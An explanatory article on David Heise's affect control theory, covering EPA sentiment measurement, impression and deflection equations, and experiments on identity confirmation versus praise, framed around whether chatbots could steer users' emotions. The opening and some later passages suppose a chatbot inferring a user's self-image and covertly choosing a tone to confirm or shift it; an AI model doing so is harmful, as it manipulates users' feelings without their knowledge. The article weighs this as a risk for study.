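# Affect control theory and the risk that conversational AI steers users' emotions by confirming their identities

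## What is affect control theory, and how does it measure a culture's feelings?

Affect control theory is a mathematical theory of everyday social behaviour developed by the American sociologist David Heise in the 1970s. It starts from the observation that words for kinds of people and acts arouse feelings that members of a culture largely share. The word "father", for example, evokes someone good and powerful, and "gangster" someone bad and powerful. Heise's central claim is that people act, and interpret what others do, in ways that keep events consistent with these feelings.

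Affect control theory uses equations to predict behaviour from numerical measures of people's feelings. A chatbot that had worked out what kind of person a user feels like (a competent professional, say, or a failure) might therefore choose a tone that fits that self-image or nudges the user towards a different one, steering the user's feelings without the user noticing. Whether a chatbot could do this depends on several claims that need separate evidence: that the feelings are measurable and shared, that people act to confirm them, that software can infer a user's identity from a conversation, and that the user's feelings change as a result. The theory also may not apply to a chatbot trained on text and human approval, because it describes people, who have limited time and attention and identities of their own to uphold.

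*Affect Control Theory*, a handbook chapter by the sociologists Robinson, Smith-Lovin and Wisecup, says the theory predicts that people feel bad when events confirm a negative identity. If a man sees himself as a failure, for example, dismissive treatment fits his picture of himself but hurts, while praise lifts his mood but contradicts that picture. A chatbot that flattered him would therefore be contradicting his identity rather than confirming it. The chapter contrasts this prediction with that of a close rival, Peter Burke's identity control theory, in which confirming any identity, even a bad one, feels good.

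### Where the theory came from

Heise built on the work of the psychologist Charles Osgood, who was interested in synaesthesia, in which a sensation in one sense calls up a sensation in another. Osgood was struck by experiments in which people who listened to classical music agreed about which colours went with it, and agreed even more when they matched colours to mood words with no music playing. He suspected that a few general dimensions of feeling lay behind the matches. In the most elaborate of the studies that followed, 100 undergraduates rated 20 concepts on 76 scales, each running between two opposed adjectives. Osgood's team then applied factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a small number of hidden dimensions behind many correlated ratings. They found three dimensions: evaluation (good or bad), which mattered most; potency (powerful or weak); and activity (lively or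 quiet).

Heise (2010) recounts in *Surveying Cultures* that some reviewers criticized Osgood's book on this work, *The Measurement of Meaning*, and largely agreed that it did not measure meaning. The linguist Uriel Weinreich proposed that the scales instead captured the emotional associations of words, and Osgood had accepted this by 1962. The scales do miss some differences in meaning. Robinson and colleagues note that "winner" and "hero" feel much alike, although one becomes a winner by beating people and a hero by rescuing them.

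Critics also suspected that the three dimensions were a quirk of English that translated scales had carried into other languages. Osgood responded with a project in 21 communities, from Finland to Thailand, in which local people supplied the adjectives and their opposites. The same three dimensions appeared. All the raters were teenage boys, mostly at urban schools. The researchers chose boys partly because girls' education varied more from country to country. The results are good evidence for the dimensions as a common framework, but much weaker evidence of how any whole population feels about a particular word.

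Heise took a way of studying how feelings change from the psychologist Harry Gollob. Gollob had asked people to rate a person in a sentence describing an event, and Heise used the method to work out how an act changes the way its actor and its target seem. He still needed to explain what motivates people to act, and for that he drew on William Powers's control model of perception. The model works like a thermostat, which compares a room's temperature with a setting and acts on the difference. In Heise's version, the setting is the culture's feelings about people and acts. He published the theory in an article in 1977 and a book in 1979. According to Robinson and colleagues, he mainly wanted to explain behaviour, including both how people perform routine roles and how they improvise when something unexpected happens. The theory's account of emotion came soon afterwards.

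### The basic terms

In affect control theory, an identity is the kind of person someone counts as in a situation, such as a professor, a student, a friend or a failure. Each identity and each act has a sentiment, the stable feeling that a culture (or an individual) attaches to it outside any particular event. Researchers write a sentiment as an EPA profile, three numbers for evaluation, potency and activity that by convention run from -4.3 to +4.3. *Affect Control Processes* (Hoey, Schröder and Alhothali, 2013) gives the profile of a professor as 1.7, 1.8, 0.5 and that of a student as 1.8, 0.7, 1.2. This means English speakers find the two about equally nice, but the professor more powerful and the student livelier.

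Suppose a professor yells at a student. To most observers, this professor seems considerably less nice than professors in general, a little less powerful and much more agitated. The temporary profile that an event produces is called an impression. Deflection is the gap between sentiments and impressions, calculated by squaring the differences on each dimension for the professor, the yelling and the student, then adding up the squares. Yelling at a student produces a much larger deflection than advising one, because people expect professors to advise students.

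According to the affect control principle, people act to keep impressions close to sentiments, and so to keep deflection low. An event confirms a person's identity when it leaves the impression of that person close to the sentiment for that identity. A professor who gives advice confirms that he or she is a professor and treats the other person as a student. People don't have to be aware of this, since theorists do the arithmetic and the people in the situation only sense what would be fitting or odd.

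Affect control theory uses "emotion" more narrowly than ordinary speech does, to mean the label people give to how they feel just after an event. It reflects both the impression the event created and how that impression compares with their identity. Robinson and colleagues give the example of a novice who feels elated when an expert compliments them, because the compliment raises them above a novice's level. Yet the theory predicts that the novice might then act to lower the expert's opinion again. The deflection drives that behaviour, and the elation is only a signal. The size of a deflection doesn't determine whether it feels pleasant or unpleasant.

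### How researchers measure a sentiment

A rater sees a word such as "professor" and a line with adjectives at either end, then marks a point on the line. In Heise's computerised version of this procedure, the evaluation line ran from "bad, awful" to "good, nice", the potency line from "little, powerless" to "big, powerful", and the activity line from "slow, old, quiet" to "fast, young, noisy".

Heise describes several practical problems that shaped the design of the scales. Raters can take a single pair of adjectives literally, as they would "sweet" and "sour" for food, so he put a cluster of adjectives at each end. With one clustered scale for each dimension, a rater could manage about a hundred words at a sitting, compared with 10 to 15 when each dimension had ten separate scales. On the older seven-point scales, a friend and God might both score "extremely good", so Heise added a further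 step, "infinitely".

The averages go into a dictionary, which in this field is a table of words and their EPA profiles. Heise chose the words for one early American dictionary by going through every entry in a 906-page general dictionary. He found about 1,200 verbs for things people do to one another, kept 600 and added 650 identities. An American survey of 2002 to 2004 covered 1,500 concepts, including settings and emotions, and each student rated a set of 100. By 2009 there were dictionaries for the United States, Canada, Ireland, Germany, Japan and China. Some drew on narrow groups. The Irish ratings, for example, came from teenagers at Catholic schools in Belfast. Newer dictionaries include a French and German one of 2,278 concepts, which Williams describes on the website of researchers who use the theory.

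Each culture needs its own dictionary because people in different cultures rate the same identities differently. When Andreas Schneider compared American and German undergraduates' ratings of more than 400 identities, the Americans rated sexual and erotic identities as worse and more active than the Germans did. The theory therefore predicts that people in these identities will feel something like passion under the German ratings, but more deviant and violent emotions under the American ones.

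### How stable and how widely shared the averages are

Heise calculated how many raters are needed for a reliable average. He uses "reliability" to mean the share of the variation in the numbers that reflects real differences between words rather than error or personal quirks.

| Raters per word | Evaluation | Potency | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
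| 30 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Thirty people are therefore enough if they belong to the same culture. The averages also change little over time. In a Canadian study of 102 identities, the ratings from 1981 accounted for roughly three quarters or more of the variation in the ratings from 1995, and the identities whose ratings did shift had been in the news or in politics between those years. Across the 1,500 American concepts, the averages for women and men correlated at 0.96 for evaluation and 0.89 for each of the other dimensions.

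Raters agree much more about goodness than about power or liveliness. In the same American data, a typical rater's scores correlated with everyone else's average at 0.83 for evaluation but only about 0.6 for potency and activity. This is partly because some raters let goodness influence their ratings on the other scales, so they marked bad things as weak, even violent ones. When Heise separated raters along these lines, a gunman scored 3.61 for potency in one group and -2.39 in the other. An average across both groups describes neither, and Heise suggested that separate dictionaries might be an improvement.

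Most of this evidence comes from students, but Ambrasat, von Scheve and colleagues (2014), in *Consensus and stratification in the affective meaning of human sociality*, surveyed 2,849 Germans selected to match the population in age, sex, income, education and region. Participants rated 909 words related to authority and community. A single shared pattern explained 58 per cent of the variation in evaluation, 30 per cent in potency and 23 per cent in activity. The researchers read this as broad consensus, which seems fair for evaluation but rather generous for activity. They also found small but systematic differences by social status. High-status people rated words for close relationships as less positive and less powerful than others did, relative to neutral words, and saw antisocial concepts as more threatening.

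Smaller groups can differ more sharply on the things that matter most to them. Robinson and colleagues describe a comparison of two American churches, one Unitarian and one founded to serve gay people. Members of the two churches felt much the same about actions but very differently about gay identities, which the Unitarians rated as worse and weaker. The theory predicts warm interactions among the second church's members, and between them and their clergy, when it uses their own ratings, but unhappy ones when it uses the Unitarians' ratings.

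The objection that averages hide such groups also comes from inside the field. In *Not Another Consensus Analysis*, a thesis that Robinson supervised, Collins (2019) points out that American researchers have routinely surveyed white, middle-class people, partly for convenience and partly because they assumed these people could accurately report the country's norms.

Heise replied to this kind of criticism that a survey of a culture doesn't need a random sample, because it records what members have in common rather than how they differ, as an opinion poll does. He saw its raters as closer to an anthropologist's informants, and the best ones as those who know the culture well. For example, a researcher studying black community life in America should question people in the homes and churches where that life takes place. Heise also tested himself as a lone informant, rating 575 items three times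 over two months. His scores were very consistent, but they matched those of other American men only about as well as Canadian ratings match American ones. He concluded that numerous raters are necessary.

The reply is sound as long as nobody mistakes a dictionary of middle-class student sentiments for a description of everyone. Its weakness is that Heise judged informants by how closely they agreed with the rest, and thought there was a case for dropping those who agreed least. By that test, someone from a different culture looks like a poor informant about this one. Among the business students in his survey, Asian-American and African-American raters did agree less with the average, and Heise allowed that growing up in a different culture might be the reason. He also conceded that sampling only from universities was a real flaw.

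An individual's feelings are harder to measure than a group's. When Heise had business students rate 16 words twice, about six weeks apart, momentary error was roughly twice as large as lasting differences between people. He took this as support for the idea that people mostly hold their culture's sentiments. It also means that a single rating is poor evidence of what a person feels. Heise estimated that about a third of single ratings miss the rater's own settled feeling by 1.4 points or more. A chatbot's designer could look up how a culture feels about a friend or a failure, but would need another way to find out whether a particular user feels like a friend or a failure, and whether that user shares the culture's feeling about it.

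## How does the theory predict what a person will do and feel next?

Once someone has decided which identities the people in a situation hold and looked up the profiles, the rest of affect control theory is arithmetic. The theory breaks social life into events, each made up of an actor, a behaviour and an object (the person acted on). In "the employee corrects the boss", each part has a profile of three numbers, so the calculation starts with nine sentiments. It produces nine impressions, and the theory's predictions about what people do and feel next depend on how the impressions differ from the sentiments.

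### How an event changes impressions

The equations that turn sentiments into impressions come from surveys. Researchers ask people to rate "employee", "correct" and "boss" separately. They also have people read a sentence in which an employee corrects a boss, then rate that particular employee, act and boss. With ratings for a few hundred such sentences (an American project in 1978 used 515), researchers can use regression, a statistical method, to find how much weight to give each initial rating when predicting each later one. Robinson and colleagues list full sets of equations for the United States, Canada, Japan and Germany.

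Heise (2002), in *Using Interact*, a tutorial for the program that does the theory's calculations, gives an American equation for how good an actor seems after an event. It has 29 terms, but most of them are small. The main ones are:

Ae′ = 0.44·Ae + 0.41·Be + 0.13·Be·Oe - 0.10·Ba - 0.25

The capital letters stand for actor, behaviour and object, and the small letters for evaluation, potency and activity, so Be is how good the behaviour is. The prime on Ae′ means the value after the event.

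The weights on Ae and Be are almost equal, so what people do affects how good they seem about as much as who they are does. Both weights are well below one and the constant is negative, so a person in a good identity will seem less good after doing something neutral, and has to keep doing good things to go on seeming good. The term for the behaviour's activity slightly lowers the result for lively acts, so quiet kindness makes a slightly better impression than boisterous kindness.

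The remaining term, Be·Oe, multiplies the goodness of the act by the goodness of the person who receives it. It is positive when somebody is nice to a good person or nasty to a bad one, and negative when the act and the target don't match. Suppose an act scores -2, which directly lowers the actor's evaluation by 0.82. This term lowers it by another 0.52 if the target scores 2, but raises it by 0.52 if the target scores -2. Treating a villain harshly therefore still lowers the actor's evaluation, but much less than treating a good person that way.

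A separate study, *Incorporating Nonverbal Behaviors into Affect Control Theory* (Rashotte, 2002), supports the two largest terms. Students rated 64 written events, each describing an act and a gesture or expression. Actors seemed better when their identity, act and expression were all good. The study was small, with about 20 people rating each group of eight events. It also doesn't settle whether the match between act and target matters, because Rashotte found no clear pattern among the products of terms she tested. She did find that the manner of an act had its own effect, making the act seem nicer when it was done in a nice way and less nice when it was done forcefully. This matters for a chatbot because it can often vary its tone separately from its content.

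### A tutor who suggests or commands

Hoey and colleagues describe a tutoring program that can present the same exercise to a student as a suggestion or as an order. They give "suggest" a profile of 1.8, 1.4, 0.8 and "command" a profile of -0.1, 1.3, 1.6. Commanding is about as powerful as suggesting, but livelier and much less nice. *Generating Emotionally Aligned Responses in Neural Dialogue Systems using Affect Control Theory* (Asghar, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2020) gives a tutor a profile of 1.5, 1.4, -0.2 and a student a profile of 1.5, 0.3, 0.7. Putting these numbers into all 29 terms of Heise's equation gives the tutor's new evaluation.

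| Part of the equation | Tutor suggests | Tutor commands |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | -0.25 | -0.25 |
| Goodness of tutors | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Goodness of the act | 0.74 | -0.04 |
| Liveliness of the act | -0.08 | -0.16 |
| Match between act and student | 0.35 | -0.02 |
| All other terms | 0.10 | -0.15 |
| **New evaluation of the tutor** | **1.52** | **0.04** |

A tutor who suggests seems almost exactly as nice as tutors in general. One who commands seems neither nice nor nasty, which is a large drop for a tutor. Just over half of the gap between the two tutors comes directly from how much nicer suggesting is than commanding. Another quarter comes from the match term, which makes the tutor who suggests seem nicer for being nice to a good person but doesn't do the same for the tutor who commands.

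These results are only illustrative, because the numbers come from different periods. The tutor and student profiles come from the 2002 to 2004 survey of Indiana University students, while the equation, for American men, comes from a tutorial whose original version dates from 1988 to 1993. Published profiles also vary. Asghar and colleagues print the student profile that appeared earlier (1.8, 0.7, 1.2), which gives the tutor an evaluation of 1.62 for suggesting and 0.10 for commanding. The gap between the two acts seems fairly robust, since the coefficients in a 1987 version of the equation, printed by Robinson and colleagues, also give a gap of about 1.5. Their constant of -0.98 is far from Heise's and is probably a misprint, but it cancels out when one act is compared with another.

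### Finding the next act

Written out in full, the deflection of an event is:

D = (Ae′ - Ae)² + (Ap′ - Ap)² + (Aa′ - Aa)² + (Be′ - Be)² + (Bp′ - Bp)² + (Ba′ - Ba)² + (Oe′ - Oe)² + (Op′ - Op)² + (Oa′ - Oa)²

In the tutor example, the first of these squares is about 2.1 for commanding and nearly zero for suggesting. The other eight require their own equations.

To predict what the tutor will do, theorists treat the act's three numbers as unknowns and look for the values that make D as small as possible. With the profiles of the tutor and student filled in, Heise's 29 terms collapse to four:

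Ae′ = 0.428 + 0.744·Be - 0.127·Bp - 0.091·Ba

The other eight impressions also reduce to a constant plus multiples of Be, Bp and Ba, because no term in the equations multiplies two of the act's own numbers. (The help page for Interact, the program that Heise's tutorial describes, includes this as a rule for anyone editing the equations.) Squaring nine expressions like this and adding them up produces a bowl-shaped surface whose height is the deflection, D, with the predicted act at the bottom. The slope there is zero in every direction, so theorists set the derivatives of D with respect to Be, Bp and Ba to zero, which gives three linear equations with three unknowns.

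If D included only the square for the tutor's evaluation, it would be (Ae′ - 1.5)², and its derivative with respect to Be would be 2 × 0.744 × (Ae′ - 1.5). The derivative is zero when Ae′ is 1.5, meaning the tutor seems exactly as nice as tutors in general. For an act as powerful and lively as suggesting, this happens when Be is 1.78, close to the actual value of 1.8 for "suggest". The other eight squares are generally smallest at somewhat different values, so the full solution is a compromise.

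The solution is a profile, and Interact searches its dictionary for the words whose profiles are closest to it. In one of Heise's examples, the ideal act of a friend towards a woman has the profile 2.3, 1.3, 0.3, and the first word on Interact's list is "please", which women rated at 2.06, 1.06, 0.21. "Hug" and "help" are closer matches, but the program filters out acts that it classes as belonging to other kinds of relationship, because a profile contains no information about what a word means. Even with these filters, Interact once suggested that a professor might "bless" a student.

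The impressions created by the first event become the starting values for the actor and the object in the next one, while the sentiments remain the target. A tutor who has just commanded a student begins the next event with an evaluation of 0.04. This contributes about 0.02 to the equation, compared with 0.66 before, so the tutor needs a much kinder act to seem like a tutor again.

Robinson and colleagues give an example of this kind of repair. An employee's most fitting act towards a boss has the profile 1.84, 0.03, 0.74, which is close to "agree with" and "obey". If the employee corrects the boss instead, the deflection is 2.0, which they consider fairly low. The employee's most fitting next act then has the profile 1.96, -0.37, 0.86, which is close to "admire", so the employee should be slightly nicer and more submissive than usual. The boss could also repair the situation by instructing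 or reassuring the employee.

The calculation can also continue for several turns. Asghar and colleagues start with a tutor who compromises with a student. The theory predicts that the student will confer with the tutor, who will then counsel the student. "Counsel" has a profile of 2.0, 1.5, -0.5, about as nice and as powerful as "suggest" but quieter.

### What the person feels

In affect control theory, an emotion is an adjective that accounts for the difference between how a person seems and how people with that identity usually seem. If a professor seems much nastier and livelier than professors in general, "angry" might be the adjective that turns an ordinary professor into this one. To find it, theorists first need to know how adjectives and identities combine. According to Heise's tutorial, the goodness of a combination such as "angry professor" is mainly

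Ce = -0.26 + 0.67·Me + 0.47·Ie

where C is the combination, M the modifying adjective and I the identity. An earlier version that Rashotte quotes, based on ratings of 64 combinations, has similar weights of 0.62 and 0.50.

When an event has just happened, the identity is known and so is the combination, because it is the impression that the event created. Only the adjective is missing. Rearranging the equation gives Me = 0.39 + 1.5·Ce - 0.7·Ie, so the impression counts for about twice as much as the identity, and the identity counts negatively. Robinson and colleagues find nearly the same proportions in the full equations, and simplify them to

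pleasantness of the emotion = 2t - f

where t is the impression and f is the sentiment for the identity. This equals t + (t - f), or how good the person seems plus how much better they seem than their identity would suggest. For the power and liveliness of the emotion, the formula is roughly 1.5t - f.

The formula explains the earlier prediction about a man who sees himself as a failure. If "failure" has an evaluation of -1.5 (an invented figure), dismissive treatment that makes him seem exactly like a failure produces an unpleasant emotion of -1.5. Praise that raises the impression of him to 0 produces a pleasant emotion of 1.5. The same impression of 0 would produce an emotion of -1.5 in someone whose identity has an evaluation of 1.5, because the impression is lower than the identity.

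By this formula, the tutor who suggests should feel fairly good (1.5) and the tutor who commands should feel bad (-1.4). Predicting the student's feelings takes a separate calculation, using the equations for the object of an act. Those equations also apply to the user when a chatbot talks to them.

A relationship can produce typical emotions because it limits how fully people can confirm their identities. In an example from Robinson and colleagues, the theory predicts that a minister will feel generous and kind when the role goes perfectly, but apprehensive or overwhelmed when dealing with sinners.

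Turning the numbers into words is harder for emotions than for acts because English has hardly any words for feelings that are pleasant but weak. Heise used the program Interact to simulate the scene in *Dracula* in which female vampires approach a young man who waits for them in "languorous ecstasy". The program labelled his emotion "cowardly". Heise attributed this to the gap in English vocabulary, but the program's profile for the young man was also wrong, since it was weak and unpleasant instead of weak and pleasant.

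In the theory, a passing emotion doesn't affect behaviour, but a lasting mood does, because it changes the identity that the person is maintaining. A father who stays angry for several rounds of an argument becomes an angry father, and he then acts to maintain that nastier and livelier identity. If someone is depressed for long enough, depression can become part of every identity they have, so that they act as a depressed parent at home and a depressed employee at work. A chatbot that tried to cheer them up would be working against a stable part of how they see themselves, whereas someone who was briefly sad would already be trying to get back to normal.

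### Changing the label instead

Some events are too disturbing for any later act to repair. Robinson and colleagues give the example of a nurse who abandons a patient, which produces a deflection of 19.0. No behaviour in the dictionary would bring it back down. The theory predicts that people will then change their view of what happened.

Using the same mathematics as before, theorists can predict an act by holding the identities fixed and solving for the behaviour. They can also predict a new label for a person by holding the behaviour fixed and solving for that person's identity. For someone who abandons a patient, the best-fitting identity has a profile of -2.34, 0.00, -0.69, which is closest to "malcontent". Observers might instead accept an excuse and relabel the act. If the patient wanted to be left alone, for example, the nurse was "accommodating" the patient, and the event no longer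 seems strange.

Observers can also relabel the patient. The solution is -1.59, 1.96, 5.85. The activity value is off the scale, so no possible identity would make it fitting for a nurse to abandon the patient. The nearest words are "outlaw", "gangster" and "mobster". Heise points out that such predictions can look like mistakes because they are unjust to the victim, but that people do think less of victims.

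When an identity is too well established to change, observers can explain the person's behaviour by adding an adjective to the identity. Someone who corrects a boss fits the profile of a "tease", but if observers all know that this person is an employee, the theory predicts that they will see a contemptuous employee. The equations find the best candidate for each kind of relabelling, but the person running them has to choose which label can change.

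### Using Interact on a real incident

Interact's user specifies everyone's identity and sex, and can add an adjective or a setting. The program uses separate ratings from men and women, and lists the acts, emotions and new labels that best fit the situation. It uses American equations for cultures that have none of their own. A newer version in the programming language R can run simulations in batches, according to the Affect Control Theory Website's *ACT-related R Packages*. BayesAct, the probabilistic version of the theory, can infer the identities that a user has to enter in Interact.

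Heise tried Interact on an incident from one of his own classes. He had set a paper without properly explaining how to get it printed. A student arrived late, complained of trouble with the printing, and asked how much time the paper was supposed to take. "As much as it takes," Heise replied, very quietly. He entered the background from the student's point of view as "professor overworks student" and "professor stymies student", and the first act that Interact listed for the student was "challenge". For the professor's response it listed "soothe", "consider", "calm" and "console", followed by "caution", the word Heise thought described his reply. The emotions it predicted for him included "self-conscious", "apprehensive" and "uneasy", all of which he thought were accurate, and the list also included "lovesick".

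The match is less impressive than it looks, because Heise adjusted the inputs until the program gave roughly the right answer. He first described the professor's lack of help as "hassle", but dropped the word because the predicted response no longer fitted what the student had done. "Discourage" produced the right response but described the event poorly, so he searched for a word with a similar profile and settled on "stymie". He was open about this and presented the exercise as a way of learning the theory. But with that much freedom to choose the words, a user could make the theory appear to predict many outcomes. In a real test, researchers would have to fix the identities and acts before anyone knew how the people responded.

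## Do people really act to confirm their identities, even unflattering ones?

In *Selective interaction as a strategy for identity maintenance*, Robinson and Smith-Lovin (1992) fixed people's identities in advance by recruiting psychology students with either very positive or relatively negative social self-esteem. Each student read a three-minute passage from the novel *Jonathan Livingston Seagull*, believing that two raters were assessing the performance. One rater gave a favourable verdict and the other an unfavourable one, in varying order. The researchers recorded how the students felt after the first verdict and which rater they later chose to interact with.

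Affect control theory predicts that praise will lift both groups' moods by about the same amount, because its formula for the pleasantness of an emotion, 2t - f, has no term that multiplies the impression by the identity. But it predicts that the students with low self-esteem will still choose the critic, whose opinion of them is closer to their own. Burke's identity control theory predicts that they will also feel good about the criticism.

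Robinson and colleagues report that affect control theory's predictions held, and that students chose the rater who confirmed their self-image even when this made them feel bad. A later review by Kwang and Swann (2010), *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?*, gives the size of the effects. It lists two experiments, with two correlations for each result. The first, here called the praise effect, measures how much better people in general respond to favourable than to unfavourable feedback. The second, the confirmation effect, measures how much that preference depends on whether they already see themselves favourably. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

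| Response | Students | Praise effect | Confirmation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feelings | 75 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| How accurate the feedback seemed | 75 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Choice of rater | 78 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The zero in the first row counts against Burke's theory. The last row supports the affect control principle, but it also shows a sizeable praise effect, so the flattering rater had some appeal across the two groups. A confirmation effect measures the difference between people with high and low self-esteem, so it can be large even if many people with low self-esteem choose praise.

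The experiments are a weaker test of affect control theory's equations, because the psychologist William Swann's self-verification theory also predicts that people with low self-esteem will choose a critic, and it doesn't use EPA profiles. Swann's theory holds that people want others to see them as they see themselves, because a stable self-view makes the world predictable. Robinson and Smith-Lovin closely followed a design that Swann and his colleagues had used in 1987, when they found almost the same pattern in people's feelings.

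### The case that people want praise

Self-enhancement theory predicts instead that everyone prefers favourable evaluations, including people who think badly of themselves. Plenty of evidence seems to support it. For example, people take credit for their successes and blame circumstances for their failures, and they tend to think they are better off than average. Some psychologists have concluded that the desire for praise overrides any desire to be seen accurately.

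Kwang and Swann object that most of this evidence fits both theories. Roughly 70 per cent of people in an ordinary sample have positive self-views, so praise both flatters them and confirms what they believe about themselves. The theories' predictions differ only for the rest. Kwang and Swann therefore combined studies that had measured both people's self-views and their responses to feedback.

| Response | Studies | People | Praise effect | Confirmation effect |
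|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments about the feedback | 38 | 3,974 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Feelings | 25 | 4,112 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Seeking feedback or evaluators | 19 | 1,624 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Relationship quality, high risk of rejection | 10 | 1,529 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Relationship quality, low risk of rejection | 5 | 862 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

Praise matters more than confirmation for how people feel, but less for what they believe about the feedback. Affect control theory predicts roughly this split. But how much people liked the person evaluating them depended about equally on praise (0.34) and confirmation (0.35).

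The result for seeking feedback is weaker than Kwang and Swann suggest. They call the difference between 0.25 and 0.22 statistically significant, but their calculation treats each participant, rather than each study, as a separate measurement. With 19 studies, the standard error is about 0.06, twice the difference, so it is unclear which motive is stronger. The differences in the other rows are large enough to remain significant after this correction.

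People's ratings also differed from their choices, which the average doesn't show. When participants rated how much they wanted to read each piece of feedback, praise had a larger effect (0.41) than confirmation (0.27). When they had to pick one, confirmation had the larger effect (0.32, compared with 0.18 for praise). A chatbot company that asked users which replies they preferred might therefore reach a different conclusion from one that tracked what they returned to.

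The risk of rejection seems to matter a great deal. Kwang and Swann argue that criticism from someone you are dating may mean they are about to leave, whereas a spouse of many years can think you are bad at sport without threatening the marriage. In an experiment by Rudich and Vallacher, where participants thought the critical evaluator was likely to reject them, the confirmation effect reversed to -0.62 and the praise effect was 0.60. Kwang and Swann left this experiment out of their averages because a person who rejects you can't go on confirming your self-view. Leaving it out is reasonable, but it favours the theory Swann developed. They also had to decide which relationship studies involved a high risk of rejection, and some of those decisions could have gone the other way. For example, they counted a spouse's view of someone's overall worth as high-risk, but a spouse's view of their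 intelligence as low-risk.

People with negative self-views also seem to need time to think before they choose an unfavourable evaluator. In experiments that Swann and other colleagues published in 1990, they chose the favourable evaluator when they had to decide quickly or keep a phone number in mind, and the unfavourable one only when they had time to consider.

These conditions conflict when people talk to a chatbot. A user has little reason to fear that the chatbot will leave, which should favour confirmation, but a user who is typing quickly and thinking about something else may prefer praise.

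A separate argument for self-enhancement is that it benefits people. Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues combined earlier studies in *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* and concluded that unrealistically positive self-views benefit personal adjustment but have mixed effects on relationships. This may help explain why so many people think well of themselves, but it doesn't show whose company someone with a poor self-view will choose.

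### Tests of how people behave

Choosing a partner is one way to protect an identity, but the affect control principle is mainly about what people do once they are talking to someone. Only one study of behaviour towards an evaluator met Kwang and Swann's criteria. It measured how much 24 participants disputed the feedback. The confirmation effect was 0.47 and the praise effect was zero.

*Culture-Constrained Affective Consistency of Interpersonal Behavior* (2013) describes the first test of affect control theory with nonverbal behaviour. The researchers filmed 60 pairs of people solving a problem together, divided the films into events, and had each event rated for friendliness, dominance and activity. They report that a computer model based on the theory accurately predicted how often different patterns of behaviour would occur and which would tend to follow which. This is better evidence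 than a questionnaire because the participants were interacting with each other. But people often return friendliness with friendliness, so a model that simply predicted that each person would copy the other's manner might also do well, and a stricter test would compare the two models.

Schröder and Scholl (2009), in *Affective dynamics of leadership*, tested the theory in a leadership experiment. Kelly (2016), in the master's thesis *Discordantly Meaningful*, cites this experiment as laboratory support for the theory's account of how leaders and employees relate. Kelly also cites a 1987 experiment in which Wiggins and Heise manipulated participants' emotions and observed the subtle differences in behaviour that the theory predicts.

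Simulating a larger group also requires predicting who acts next. Heise's program GroupSimulator calculates both who takes the next turn and what they do, for groups of up to 25 people, according to the *Group Simulator Guide*. *Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) cites earlier work in which a model based on the theory simulated a jury's deliberations and reproduced important properties of the human data. A simulation can reproduce such properties without correctly predicting which juror will speak next.

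Researchers have tested the theory's predictions about feelings in a much wider range of situations, mostly by asking people to imagine them. In a study that Robinson and colleagues describe, Heise and Calhan gave students 128 situations, such as flattering a professor or being condemned by an evangelist, and asked how they would feel. The students usually chose an emotion close to the predicted one and rarely chose one far from it. But they may have been reporting what people in their culture are supposed to feel. The theory's equations come from the same kind of shared knowledge, so a match between the predictions and the students' answers is less surprising than a match with feelings in a real encounter would be.

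Fieldwork by Francis, which Robinson and colleagues also describe, suggests how feelings might change when an identity does. She studied a support group for divorced people and another for bereaved people. Many members arrived believing they had failed at marriage or were responsible for a partner's suffering. The leaders encouraged them to take on better and more powerful identities, and to see their former partners as more to blame, rather than working directly on the sadness. This fits the theory's claim that feelings depend on identities, but a study of two groups with no comparison group can't show that the new identities caused any improvement.

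### Do people find low-deflection events more likely?

If people act to keep deflection low, low-deflection events should be common, and people should judge them likely. Smith-Lovin and Douglass tested this in their study of the Unitarian church and the church founded to serve gay people. They wrote 60 short descriptions of events. For a third of them they took the act from simulations with the gay church's ratings, for another third from simulations with the Unitarians' ratings, and for the rest they chose it at random. Seven members of the gay church judged events more likely when the act came from simulations with their own group's ratings than when it came from those with the Unitarians'. Seven judges is a small number, but the result suggests that a group's own dictionary predicts its members' judgments better than an outside one does.

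Kelly ran a larger test. Respondents saw 81 incomplete events, such as a child doing something to a coward, and chose from nine sets of acts that ranged from laughing with someone to seizing them. The sample included 90 students, and Kelly repeated the survey with 99 online workers. Each additional point of deflection reduced the expected number of people choosing an act by about 5 per cent. People also favoured nicer acts, regardless of deflection.

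Kelly's second experiment tested whether people also need an event to make sense within a social institution, such as medicine, marriage or the law. A surgeon and a police officer may have similar EPA profiles, but arresting someone is part of only the police officer's role. Kelly asked students to rate, from 0 to 100, the likelihood of events that either fitted an institution or clashed with it.

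| Type of event | Example | Deflection of example | Average rating for the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits an institution, high deflection | The priest forgives the murderer | 19.6 | 80 |
| Fits an institution, low deflection | The policewoman arrests the suspect | 1.8 | 89 |
| Clashes with institutions, low deflection | The plumber injects the physician with medicine | 3.9 | 12 |

The students thought the priest's forgiveness was more likely than the plumber's injection, although deflection alone would predict the reverse by a wide margin. In Kelly's statistical model, fitting an institution added 78 points to an event's rating, while each point of deflection took away 0.8. Going from the lowest deflection in the experiment to the highest would therefore lower an event's rating by only about 15 points.

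The experiment is small, with 74 students and 15 events, and Kelly dropped three events after reading the students' explanations. One was "the CEO hires the secretary", which was supposed to be obviously likely, but students objected that chief executives have other people to do that. Another was "the rabbi marries the bride", which some took to mean that the rabbi was the groom.

Kelly concludes that deflection affects an event's plausibility only when the event makes institutional sense. The experiment can't establish this because it included no high-deflection events that clashed with an institution, so it can't show whether deflection still matters when there is a clash. It does show that low deflection isn't enough to make an event plausible.

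The theory allows for people reinterpreting odd events until the deflection falls. This could explain why students thought it quite likely that a competitor would threaten a champion, even though that event has a deflection of 18.8. Kelly suggests that they pictured an ambitious athlete competing with a defensive one on a tennis court, which has a deflection of only 6.7. This is plausible, but a researcher who rewords an event after seeing the answers has the same freedom that Heise had with the incident in his class.

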